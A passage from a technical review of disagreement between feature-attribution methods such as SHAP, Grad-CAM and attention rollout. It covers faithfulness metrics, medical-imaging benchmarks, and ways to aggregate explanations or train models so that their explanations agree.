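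The five choices can explain a conflict between SHAP and Grad-CAM. For example, let a network's last feature map have three cells with values $A = (1, 1, 0.9)$, and let the class score be $A_1 A_2 + 0.7\,A_3 = 1.63$. The gradients are 1, 1 and 0.7. Grad-CAM multiplies each cell by the average gradient, 0.9, to get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, so the third cell ranks first under SHAP but last under Grad-CAM.

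| Choice | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | class score with absent cells set to zero | none, because it removes no cells |
| Reference | zero | none |
| Path | none | none, because it uses the gradient only at the input |
| Perturbed inputs | all subsets of the cells | none |
| Conservation | no rule between layers, but values sum to the score, 1.63 | no rule, and values sum to 2.61 |

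Both tools score the same cells and explain the same class score, so feature size and output scale cannot cause the conflict. The next step is to change one part of the calculation at a time. If Grad-CAM uses each cell's own gradient instead of the average, its scores become 1, 1 and 0.63. The third cell still ranks last, so averaging did not cause the conflict. Each new score also equals how much the class score changes when that cell alone is set to zero, so the new scores differ from the SHAP values only in how they treat the interaction between the first two cells. Removal and Shapley values differ in the same way in the three-feature model.

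The two maps are therefore compatible. The first two cells matter only together, and as a pair they add 1 to the score, more than the third cell's 0.63. A doctor reading the maps should look at the two regions together instead of choosing between the maps.

With a real network, the methods would differ in more choices at once. The developer would first run SHAP on the class score instead of the probability, use patches that match the Grad-CAM grid, draw enough samples for the ranking to stabilize, and try a second way of filling in absent patches.

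Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually ill-posed, because each explanation is meaningful only relative to its assumptions. Taken strictly, this suggests that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function. If two exact calculations of the same quantity differ, at least one contains an error, but calculations of different quantities can differ even when both are correct. The opposing view is that different quantities complement each other. Schlegel and Hänsch cite climate-modelling work by Mamalakis and colleagues, which found that different baselines revealed different aspects of what a network had learned. They view pixel shuffling similarly, because it shows that their flood network depends on continuous boundaries.

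The strict view is right about detecting errors but too narrow for learning about a model. Marginal and conditional SHAP have different value functions, and they give $x_4$ scores of 0 and 0.35 respectively. Together, these scores show that the model does not use $x_4$ but that $x_4$ is related to something the model does use. Herbinger and colleagues, who split the data into regions to reduce such differences, prove that the gap between marginal and conditional explanations comes from dependence between features. But comparing explanations in this way works only if the reader knows which choice differs and the other choices are the same. If a SHAP chart with an unstated baseline conflicts with a Grad-CAM map from an unstated layer, the cause could be an interaction, a correlation or an artificial replacement value, and the reader cannot tell which from the conflict alone.

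## Testing conflicting explanations against the model and against known answers

A developer whose tools conflict can also test each explanation separately. Deletion and insertion tests remove or add the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. Mask tests compare a heatmap with a region experts outlined, so they measure plausibility. With synthetic data, the researcher decides which features determine the right answer and can check whether an explanation finds them. This check settles a conflict only if the model learned to use those features.

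### Removing or keeping the top features

DeYoung and colleagues defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures that Eggen and colleagues used for BERT. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $R$ the set of top-ranked features, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them and $x_R$ the input with nothing else. Then

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R).$$

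A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the features in $R$, and low sufficiency, because those features are nearly enough on their own to produce it. Both scores depend on how many features $R$ contains, so *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens.

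Suppose a model's output is 0.9 and two explanations rank its features differently. Removing the top features of each gives these outputs:

| Share removed | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| top 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| top 20% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| top 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average drop | 0.43 | 0.38 |

A has the larger average drop, but B has the larger drop at 20 per cent (0.45 compared with 0.40 for A). A researcher can make either explanation look better by reporting only one of these results.

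A deletion test for images works similarly, but it removes pixels step by step and measures the area under the curve of outputs, where a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one score.

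These tests can also contradict one another. Take a simplified network that scores a photograph for "ulcer" and looks at three regions, the two halves of a wound and the reddened skin around it. It adds 0.5 if at least one half of the wound is visible and 0.4 if the skin is visible, so the full photograph scores 0.9. One explanation names the left half of the wound and another names the skin:

| Region named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
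|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of wound | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Skin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Removing the left half of the wound changes the prediction less than removing the skin does, because the network can still use the right half. The skin therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, but the wound scores better on sufficiency because half of it, shown alone, supports the prediction more than the skin alone does.

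Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. A third measure, infidelity, also tests the sizes of the attributions. For a random change $I$ that is subtracted from the input, it compares the change in output that the attributions $\phi$ predict with the actual change:

$$\mathrm{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better, but an explanation can have lower infidelity than another and still rank the features wrongly. For the model $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, removing the first feature lowers the output by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 1. Infidelity here is the mean squared difference between each attribution and the matching drop in output. The attributions 30 and 10 have the right order but an infidelity of 405, while 1.9 and 2.0 have the wrong order and an infidelity of 1.1. *Navigating Disagreement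 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Grad-CAM and attention rollout on foot ulcers

Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, applied both mask and deletion tests to two separate explanations of the same network, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. The network outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs, passing each image through convolutional layers, then a six-layer transformer with 576 tokens, then more convolutional layers that rebuild the outline. They trained it on 810 photographs and compared the two explanations on 200 others, using expert-drawn outlines.

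| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Highest point inside the wound (pointing game) | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Intersection over union with the wound | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion minus deletion | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM matched the wound better on the first two measures and worse on the third. A small bright spot in the middle of a wound would produce this pattern, because nearly all of the attribution would lie inside the wound's outline but cover only a tiny part of its area.

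Rollout did better than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion (p = 0.038), but the effect was small, with a mean difference of 0.15 standard deviations of the differences between the methods. If those differences follow a normal distribution, rollout would beat Grad-CAM on only about 56 per cent of photographs, so the result does little to help a doctor choose between the two explanations for a single photograph.

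Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout is more faithful to the model's computation, but both maps have negative scores. If insertion and deletion fill in missing pixels the same way, a random pixel order scores zero on average, because the network then receives equally random sets of pixels in both tests. So both maps may have done worse than chance, but the study didn't test a random order to check this. It also treats scores closer to zero as better, although on the usual scale a good map scores well above zero.

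The sizes of the scores are also puzzling. The study reports the areas separately for a subset of 50 photographs, and subtracting them gives about −0.010 for Grad-CAM and −0.008 for rollout. These scores are roughly a tenth the size of those for all 200 photographs, and the study does not explain the difference.

The transformer may also contribute little to the outlines, which is another reason for caution. When Asare and colleagues retrained the network without it, the overlap between predicted and expert outlines was 0.808, compared with 0.804 for the full network. The full network could still rely on its transformer, but it also has connections that carry image features around the transformer, which rollout cannot describe. One reason Asare and colleagues give for keeping the transformer is that it makes the rollout analysis possible.

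### Why mask tests and deletion tests favour different maps

In the simplified ulcer network, a map that ranks both halves of the wound first agrees perfectly with an expert's outline of the wound. A map that ranks the skin first does not. Here are their scores as the regions disappear or reappear one at a time, with straight lines between the points for the areas:

| Order | Scores in deletion | Area | Scores in insertion | Area | Insertion minus deletion |
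|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left half, right half, skin | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.58 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| skin, left half, right half | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.48 | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 | +0.10 |

The map that matches the outline gets a negative score. There are two reasons:

- **The network uses something outside the outline.** Deletion rewards a map for finding the skin, while the mask test counts the skin as an error.
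- **The two halves of the wound are interchangeable.** Removing the first half changes nothing, so the deletion test penalises a map that starts there, even though the whole wound adds more to the score than the skin does.

Either could explain the result for foot ulcers, and so could artefacts of deletion. Deleting the pixels highlighted by a scattered map removes parts of the whole photograph, which may disrupt the network's prediction even if those pixels are not the ones it normally uses. To separate these possibilities, one could keep the wound intact and replace the surrounding skin with skin from another photograph. If the predicted outline hardly changes, the network does not need the surroundings, and rollout's better score is weak evidence of which regions the network uses.

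Deletion tests do not always favour attention-based maps. Barekatain and Glocker, in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), compared Grad-CAM with a version of rollout that weights attention by gradients. They used 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. The table gives insertion minus deletion, calculated from their separate results:

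| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.16 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeiT | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | +0.48 | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

On ultrasound, Grad-CAM beat rollout on this combined score for all four models, but on blood cells rollout did better for ViT and Swin. Barekatain and Glocker's claim that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout across all four models therefore does not hold for blood cells. The best method depends on the model, so a developer cannot choose one based on a study of a different model.

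### Expert boxes on four medical datasets

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) compared three methods using only mask tests. They trained Vision Transformers to detect colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone abnormalities. For each task, they trained one model from scratch and three from different kinds of pretraining. Medical experts drew a box around the diseased region in 50 images per dataset.

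The three methods were Grad-CAM, the classification token's attention in the last layer, and the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues. For the overlap score, Chung and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of pixels, drew the tightest box around them and compared it with the experts' box. The table averages their results over the four models, with the pointing game first and intersection over union second:

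| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Attention | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.56 |
| Breast tumours | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.07 |
| Oesophagus | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.51 |
| Bones | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Grad-CAM came last on every dataset. Attention's highest point fell inside the box slightly more often, and the method of Chefer and colleagues covered the box slightly better. Those two differences are small for 50 images. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the most important location and Chefer's method for everything else.

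Pretraining strongly affected the results. The three pretrained polyp models all had an accuracy between 99.5 and 99.8 per cent, yet attention's highest point fell inside the box for 36, 68 and 96 per cent of images. A mask test cannot show whether attention explains the 36 per cent model poorly or whether that model recognises polyps by something outside the box. Chung and colleagues raise this problem, noting that models can rely on accidental correlations. They also found that the boxes for bones and the oesophagus often include large areas of healthy tissue, which raises every method's score. They recommend exact outlines for future tests.

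### Polyp outlines and an artefact in endoscopy images

In an October 2026 benchmark, *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer to sort photographs of the digestive tract into eight classes. They then generated explanations for the "polyps" class on up to 500 new images in which a doctor had traced the polyp's exact outline.

| Model and method | Images | Highest point inside polyp | Share of attribution inside polyp |
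|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.868 | 0.553 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 50 | 0.600 | 0.431 |
| ResNet-50, SHAP | 50 | 0.500 | 0.270 |
| Vision Transformer, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.728 | 0.575 |
| Vision Transformer, attention rollout | 500 | 0.624 | 0.325 |
| Vision Transformer, LIME | 50 | 0.580 | 0.325 |
| Vision Transformer, SHAP | 50 | 0.500 | 0.252 |

Polyps covered about 15 per cent of the image, so a map that spread its attribution evenly would score about 0.15 in the last column. All the methods did better than this. The foot-ulcer study gives no reference level, so rollout's score of 0.102 there is hard to judge.

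The two measures rank the models differently. Grad-CAM's highest point was on the polyp more often for ResNet-50, but the Vision Transformer had a larger share of its attribution inside the polyp. Both differences are statistically significant.

Grad-CAM also did better than attention rollout here, but in Chung and colleagues' study it did worse than attention on the same type of transformer. The studies used different attention maps and computed Grad-CAM at different points, one at the last self-attention step and the other at the output of the last transformer block. Because "Grad-CAM" can refer to several calculations on transformers, neither result shows how it compares with attention in general.

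Asare, Sagoe and Kissi then tested whether a model was relying on a small green inset that shows the endoscope's position in many of the photographs. The inset appears in 97 per cent of images of the normal caecum, the start of the large intestine, and in none from the upper digestive tract, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In 40 images they measured how much attribution fell on the inset, which covered 18.3 per cent of the area. For the Vision Transformer, Grad-CAM placed only 13.3 per cent there, while attention rollout placed 23.9 per cent. A user who saw only the Grad-CAM result would probably conclude that the model was not using the shortcut, while one who saw only the rollout result would suspect that it was.

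They covered the inset with a black box in all 149 test images that contained it:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 4.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.3% | 89.3% | 8.1% |
| MobileViT-S | 96.6% | 87.2% | 10.7% |

The Vision Transformer lost nine correct predictions and gained three, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives the rollout result some support but doesn't confirm it, because the black box itself might have disturbed the model. The effect was much clearer for MobileViT-S, a smaller transformer hybrid that had been the most accurate of the three models on the original test images. It lost 14 correct predictions and gained none.

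The amount of attribution on the inset did not reliably show which model depended on it. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all placed more attribution on the inset than its area would predict, yet removing the inset affected ResNet-50 less than any other model. The three methods therefore agreed on a feature that the model's decisions hardly depended on. They may still have been right that the inset influenced the scores, since a score can change without changing the decision.

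### Attention and SHAP on synthetic spectra

Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues tested attention and SHAP on data with a known answer in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (August 2025). They generated spectra, each a curve with three separate peaks and random noise, and trained a transformer with one attention layer to predict the height of the first peak. They drew the peak heights independently, so the other two peaks contained no information about the first peak's height. On 500 new spectra, the model's error was about 4 per cent of the average height, which it could achieve only by using the region around the first peak.

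For each spectrum, Slautin and colleagues averaged the attention that every position received and took the absolute SHAP value of every position. They fitted a single bell curve to each of the two profiles and compared it with the true peak:

| Property of the fitted curve | Attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the peak's position | 0.08 (about 3%) | 0.31 (about 13%) |
| Correlation with the true position | 0.97 | 0.45 |
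| Tracks the true height of the peak | no | yes |
| Tracks the true width of the peak | no | no |

Attention was better at showing where the relevant peak was, but SHAP was better at reflecting its height. Slautin and colleagues say this is because SHAP measures how far the prediction is from the prediction for an average spectrum, while attention mainly reflects which positions are relevant.

This may also explain part of SHAP's error in position. If a peak is close to average height, the prediction is close to the average too, and the SHAP values across the spectrum can all be small. A curve fitted to such small values may be centered in the wrong place, even if the values are correct. A test therefore favors attention if it measures only how well a method locates the relevant feature, and SHAP if it measures how well the method estimates the feature's effect on the prediction.

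The result does not show that attention reliably explains the predictions of language models. In this model, one attention layer operates almost directly on the spectrum, and the relevant information is in one place. In a deep language model, the hidden states mix information from many words, and several words can support the same prediction. Slautin and colleagues make the same point about their simpler models and say that the known limitations of attention still apply.

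A more general weakness of known answers is that they describe how the data arose, while a model may have learned something else, such as a copy of the relevant feature. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the copy would then be faithful to the model but wouldn't match the known answer. Slautin and colleagues avoided this problem by making the peaks independent and checking the model's error on new spectra.

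### Tests that favour one method

When a test removes half the pixels of a photograph, the resulting image is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output may drop because relevant evidence is gone or because the image looks strange. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch had this problem with their flood images, where the network classified random noise as water.

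ROAR removes the top features from all the training data and retrains the model, so that inputs without those features resemble the data it was trained on. However, the retrained model is different from the original. If it learns to predict the same answer from other features, its accuracy stays high, even if the original relied entirely on the removed ones.

A test can also share its removal rule with one of the methods. For example, a method might score each feature by replacing it with grey and measuring the drop in output. If the test also replaces a single feature with grey, no other method can beat this one, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the ranking. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which some researchers check whether the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Methods with the completeness property, such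 as integrated gradients, pass this check automatically. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises its attributions directly for the insertion and deletion curves. A high score on those curves then shows that the optimisation worked, so the study also uses other tests, such as finding the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes another bias in removal tests. These tests usually rank features by the absolute size of their scores, ignoring their signs, so a method can lose points for correctly identifying opposing evidence. This may have lowered SHAP's comprehensiveness on film reviews in Eggen and colleagues' tests. To avoid this bias, a developer can remove supporting and opposing features in separate tests and check that the output moves in the predicted direction each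 time.

### When the tests themselves disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop paper, compared faithfulness metrics for explanations of individual predictions on tabular data. The metrics disagreed, so users could not tell from them which explanation was most faithful. Someone using such metrics to choose between attention and SHAP therefore also has to choose which metric to trust, such as comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

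Chan and colleagues compared the reliability of six measures for evaluating explanations. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave better scores to faithful explanations and were quick to compute, which is why *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses them. But, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a reliable measure can still assess something other than what the user wants to know. In the ulcer network, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both calculated without error, yet they give better scores to different regions.

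Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness measure into three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first choice, since comprehensiveness removes the top features and sufficiency keeps only those. The conflict between explanations A and B comes from how the results are combined, because the model's outputs are the same whether one averages them or looks only at 20 per cent.

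How an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a bank's proposed procedure, which compares fixed-size sets of reasons by their average Shapley-based contribution. They find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

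The same reasoning helps in choosing between A and B. If a display highlights only the top 20 per cent of features, the result at 20 per cent is more relevant, and B is the better choice for a claim about which features the output depends on. If users can scroll through the whole ranking, the average is more relevant and favours A. Neither result shows whether the highlighted features would be enough for the prediction on their own, because both come from removing features. To claim that they are, the developer would have to measure sufficiency.

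## Averaging explanations, splitting the data and training for agreement

Faithfulness tests help a developer choose between conflicting explanations, while other methods try to reduce the conflict. Without changing the model, a developer can average the explanations or compare them within groups of similar cases. A developer can also change the model, either by training it so that its explanations agree or by switching to a network whose explanations are more stable.

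### Averaging attention with Shapley values

Scores need a common scale before anyone can average them. In the three-word text with *the*, *dreadful* and *fun*, the attention weights already sum to one, so we can divide the absolute Shapley values by their total to match:

| | *the* | *dreadful* | *fun* | Order by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | the, dreadful, fun |
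| Shapley value, absolute and scaled | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.24 | dreadful, fun, the |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 | dreadful, the, fun |
| Average with the Shapley signs kept | 0.37 | −0.16 | 0.17 | the, fun, dreadful |

The average ranks the words in an order that neither explanation gives, and any weight on attention between 0.16 and 0.61 produces the same order. The score of 0.37 for *the* is hard to interpret because it is neither the word's share of the attention nor its effect on the output.

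Keeping the signs makes the result worse, because the attention weights count as positive scores and cancel half of the negative score for *dreadful*. The word that made the review negative then ranks last.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) show in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* that the mean of several explanations minimises the sum of squared distances to them, while the median of each feature's scores minimises the sum of absolute distances. Both therefore optimise closeness to the explanations rather than to the model.

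They also prove that the error of the mean is at most the average error of the individual methods, and conclude that averaging does better than using one method alone. The proof doesn't support this, because the best single method can have an error much smaller than that average. Suppose we want to know what each word adds to the output, which is its attention weight times its score. Scaled in the same way, the correct answer is (0, 0.86, 0.14). The distance from this answer is 0.82 for attention, 0.30 for the Shapley values and 0.55 for their average, so averaging is better here than choosing attention but worse than choosing the Shapley values.

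An average can also be harder to read than the explanations it combines. If one explanation gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each gives importance to only one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads it evenly across both. Bhatt and colleagues propose two algorithms that search between the explanations for a combination with lower entropy. Lower entropy means that fewer features carry most of the importance, not that the explanation is more accurate. For one handwritten digit, the simplest single explanation had an entropy of 3.69, and the algorithms reached 3.58 and 3.21.

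Their other method, AVA, averages the Shapley values of the training cases closest to the input, giving closer cases more weight. On hospital data for predicting sepsis, the average difference between the explanations of similar patients was 0.47 with SHAP and 0.31 with AVA. However, because AVA builds a patient's explanation entirely from her neighbours' Shapley values, the explanation won't show if the model treats her differently from them. Bhatt and colleagues report AVA's sensitivity and complexity but not its faithfulness.

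### Weights optimised for robustness or faithfulness

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for every prediction:

1. Compute attributions with several methods, seven in the main experiments, and normalise them.
2. Draw 50 random changes to the image and use them to estimate a quality measure. This can be infidelity or average sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly.
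3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that give the weighted mean the best estimated quality. This is a convex quadratic problem, so standard software can find the optimum.

A theorem in the paper shows where the gain comes from. For infidelity, with weights $\omega_m$ on the attributions $\phi^m$ and a weighted mean $\bar\phi$, it reads

$$\mathrm{infid}(\bar\phi) = \sum_m \omega_m\, \mathrm{infid}(\phi^m) - \mathbb{E}_I \sum_m \omega_m \bigl(I^\top(\phi^m - \bar\phi)\bigr)^2.$$

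The last term is larger when the methods predict different changes in the output. Disagreement therefore helps, because errors in different directions cancel. If all the methods make the same error, the term is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 200 new random changes per image. These are the results for average sensitivity, where lower is better:

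| | VGG16 | AlexNet | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | MLPMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Plain mean | 0.596 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.586 | 0.663 |
| Weights for robustness | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.473 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.471 | 0.792 | 0.696 |
| Weights for both | 0.456 | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.536 | 0.483 |

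For infidelity, where lower is also better, they used a partly different set of methods and networks, including two transformers, DeiT and Swin:

| | DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.604 | 2.916 | 0.478 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| Plain mean | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.377 |
| Weights for robustness | 2.678 | 2.956 | 0.483 | 0.407 | 0.366 |
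| Weights for faithfulness | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Weights for both | 2.514 | 2.729 | 0.467 | 0.339 | 0.341 |

The plain mean did worse than the best individual method in nine of the ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The optimised weights beat every individual method on the measure they were optimised for. A fixed set of weights would not achieve this, because the best weights differed between networks and, for many methods, ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images.

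Robustness alone is a risky target, because a heatmap that did not depend on the model at all could be perfectly robust. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, was the most robust single method on three of the four networks where it was tested. But Elangovan and Ting (2026) point out in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that Adebayo and colleagues found this method can act as an edge detector that hardly depends on what the model has learned.

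Faithfulness gains also depend on the test. On ResNet18, the weights optimised for infidelity kept their advantage when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean instead of blurred values. But in a test that removed the top 10 per cent of pixels, these weights did worse than those optimised for robustness, scoring −2.66 against −3.36 (lower is better).

The three-word text shows how the removal rule can determine the weights in the average. Suppose we choose the weighted average of attention and Shapley values that comes closest, in squared distance, to the scaled effects of removing each word. The best weight on attention is 0.72 if the remaining attention weights adjust after a removal, and 0 if they stay fixed.

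Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the average. They suggest combining sufficiently diverse methods, and in their additional tests, more methods and greater diversity helped.

### Rankings that penalise sign conflicts

Signed scores can cancel in an average. If three methods give a feature the scores $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the mean is zero although none of the scores is. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, avoid this by averaging ranks. They rank the features by absolute score under three methods (DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layerwise relevance propagation) and compute

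$$a_j = \frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\, r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,(1 + 0.15\,n_j).$$

Here $r_{lj}$ is the rank of feature $j$ under method $l$, and $n_j$ is the number of methods that disagree on its sign. The feature with the lowest $a_j$ comes first. The weights $w_{lj}$ are larger for scores close to zero, which pushes unimportant features down the list.

For example, suppose three methods rank blood pressure 2, 2 and 3, and age 3, 3 and 2. With equal weights, their average ranks are 2.33 and 2.67, so blood pressure comes ahead of age. If one method gives blood pressure the opposite sign from the other two, blood pressure's average rises to $2.33 \times 1.15 = 2.68$ and age moves ahead.

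Vascotto and colleagues treat a sign conflict as a symptom of instability, but it can also arise because the methods use different baselines. If a patient's blood pressure is above one method's baseline and below another's, both signs are correct. The penalty would then demote a feature the model relies on heavily. The final ranking has no signs, so a doctor who sees only the ranking wouldn't know about the conflict. Attention weights could contribute to the ranks, but not to the sign comparison.

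The method also flags uncertain explanations. Vascotto and colleagues slightly change each input and measure the rank correlation between the original and new explanations. They label an explanation uncertain if the correlation averages at least 0.80 but similar cases have lower values. This check tests robustness, so an explanation that passes it can still be wrong.

### Splitting the data into regions

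GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, keeps the explanations separate and looks for groups of cases in which they agree. It targets two causes of conflict: interactions, and dependence between features. For a region $\Omega$ of the data, it measures the disagreement between explanations $\phi^1$ and $\phi^2$ as

$$R(\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega} \Bigl[ \sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi^1_i(x) - \phi^2_i(x)\bigr) \Bigr],$$

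where $\ell$ is, for instance, the square. Both explanations draw their replacement values only from cases in $\Omega$. GRANITE looks for a set of regions with the smallest total disagreement by growing a decision tree:

1. For every feature, it tries up to 40 split points and calculates the disagreement on each side.
2. It keeps the split with the lowest total and repeats the search within both parts.
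3. It stops at a set depth, or when a further split would leave fewer than 20 cases in a region.
4. It then removes splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify another region.

The model $x_1 x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$ shows what this does. Let each feature be −1 or +1 with equal probability and independent of the others, and explain the input (1, 1, 1):

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
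|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature, all data | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value, all data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Add one feature, all data | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Any of the three, within the region $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Within the region, $x_2$ never varies, so the model reduces to $x_1 + 0.7\,x_3$ and the interaction disappears. The three calculations now agree, but they give $x_2$ a score of zero. They explain only why the prediction for this case differs from predictions for other cases with $x_2 = 1$. The user has to see the definition of the region along with the scores, or $x_2$ will look irrelevant.

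Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals, using boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on test data. The table gives the percentage of the original disagreement that remained, as the range across the three models:

| Cause of conflict, and what the explanations describe | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
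|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
| Interactions, importance across the data | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| Feature dependence, single predictions | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Feature dependence, importance across the data | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, so a few splits removed most of the conflict. The splits also showed that the model's predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single curve for the effect of the hour would blur these two patterns.

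This is stronger evidence than a successful average, because the model is unchanged and the conflict disappears when a known cause is removed. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. Smooth interactions may require many regions, and Herbinger and colleagues concede that full agreement can take so many splits that the result is hard to interpret. They tested only tabular data. They also define disagreement only as differences in how methods fill in absent features or treat interactions. Attention weights involve neither step, so GRANITE gives no reason to expect attention and SHAP to agree within a region.

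### Training a model for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, reward agreement during training. Their method, PEAR, compares the attributions $E_1$ and $E_2$ from two explanation methods for each training case and adds the result to the usual classification loss:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr].$$

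Here $s$ is Spearman's correlation between the rankings by absolute score, and $p$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the scores, which also reacts to sign conflicts. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on agreement. (The published equation has a plus sign before the correlations, but minimising it would reward disagreement, contrary to the paper's stated aim.)

Training requires gradients, so both explanation methods must be differentiable, and a smooth approximation must replace the ranking step. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new data. Agreement also rose between methods that were not part of the loss, for example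 from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME.

The cost in accuracy was usually small. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, with $\mu = 0.75$ for the PEAR models:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | PEAR, $\lambda = 0.5$ | PEAR, $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
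| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

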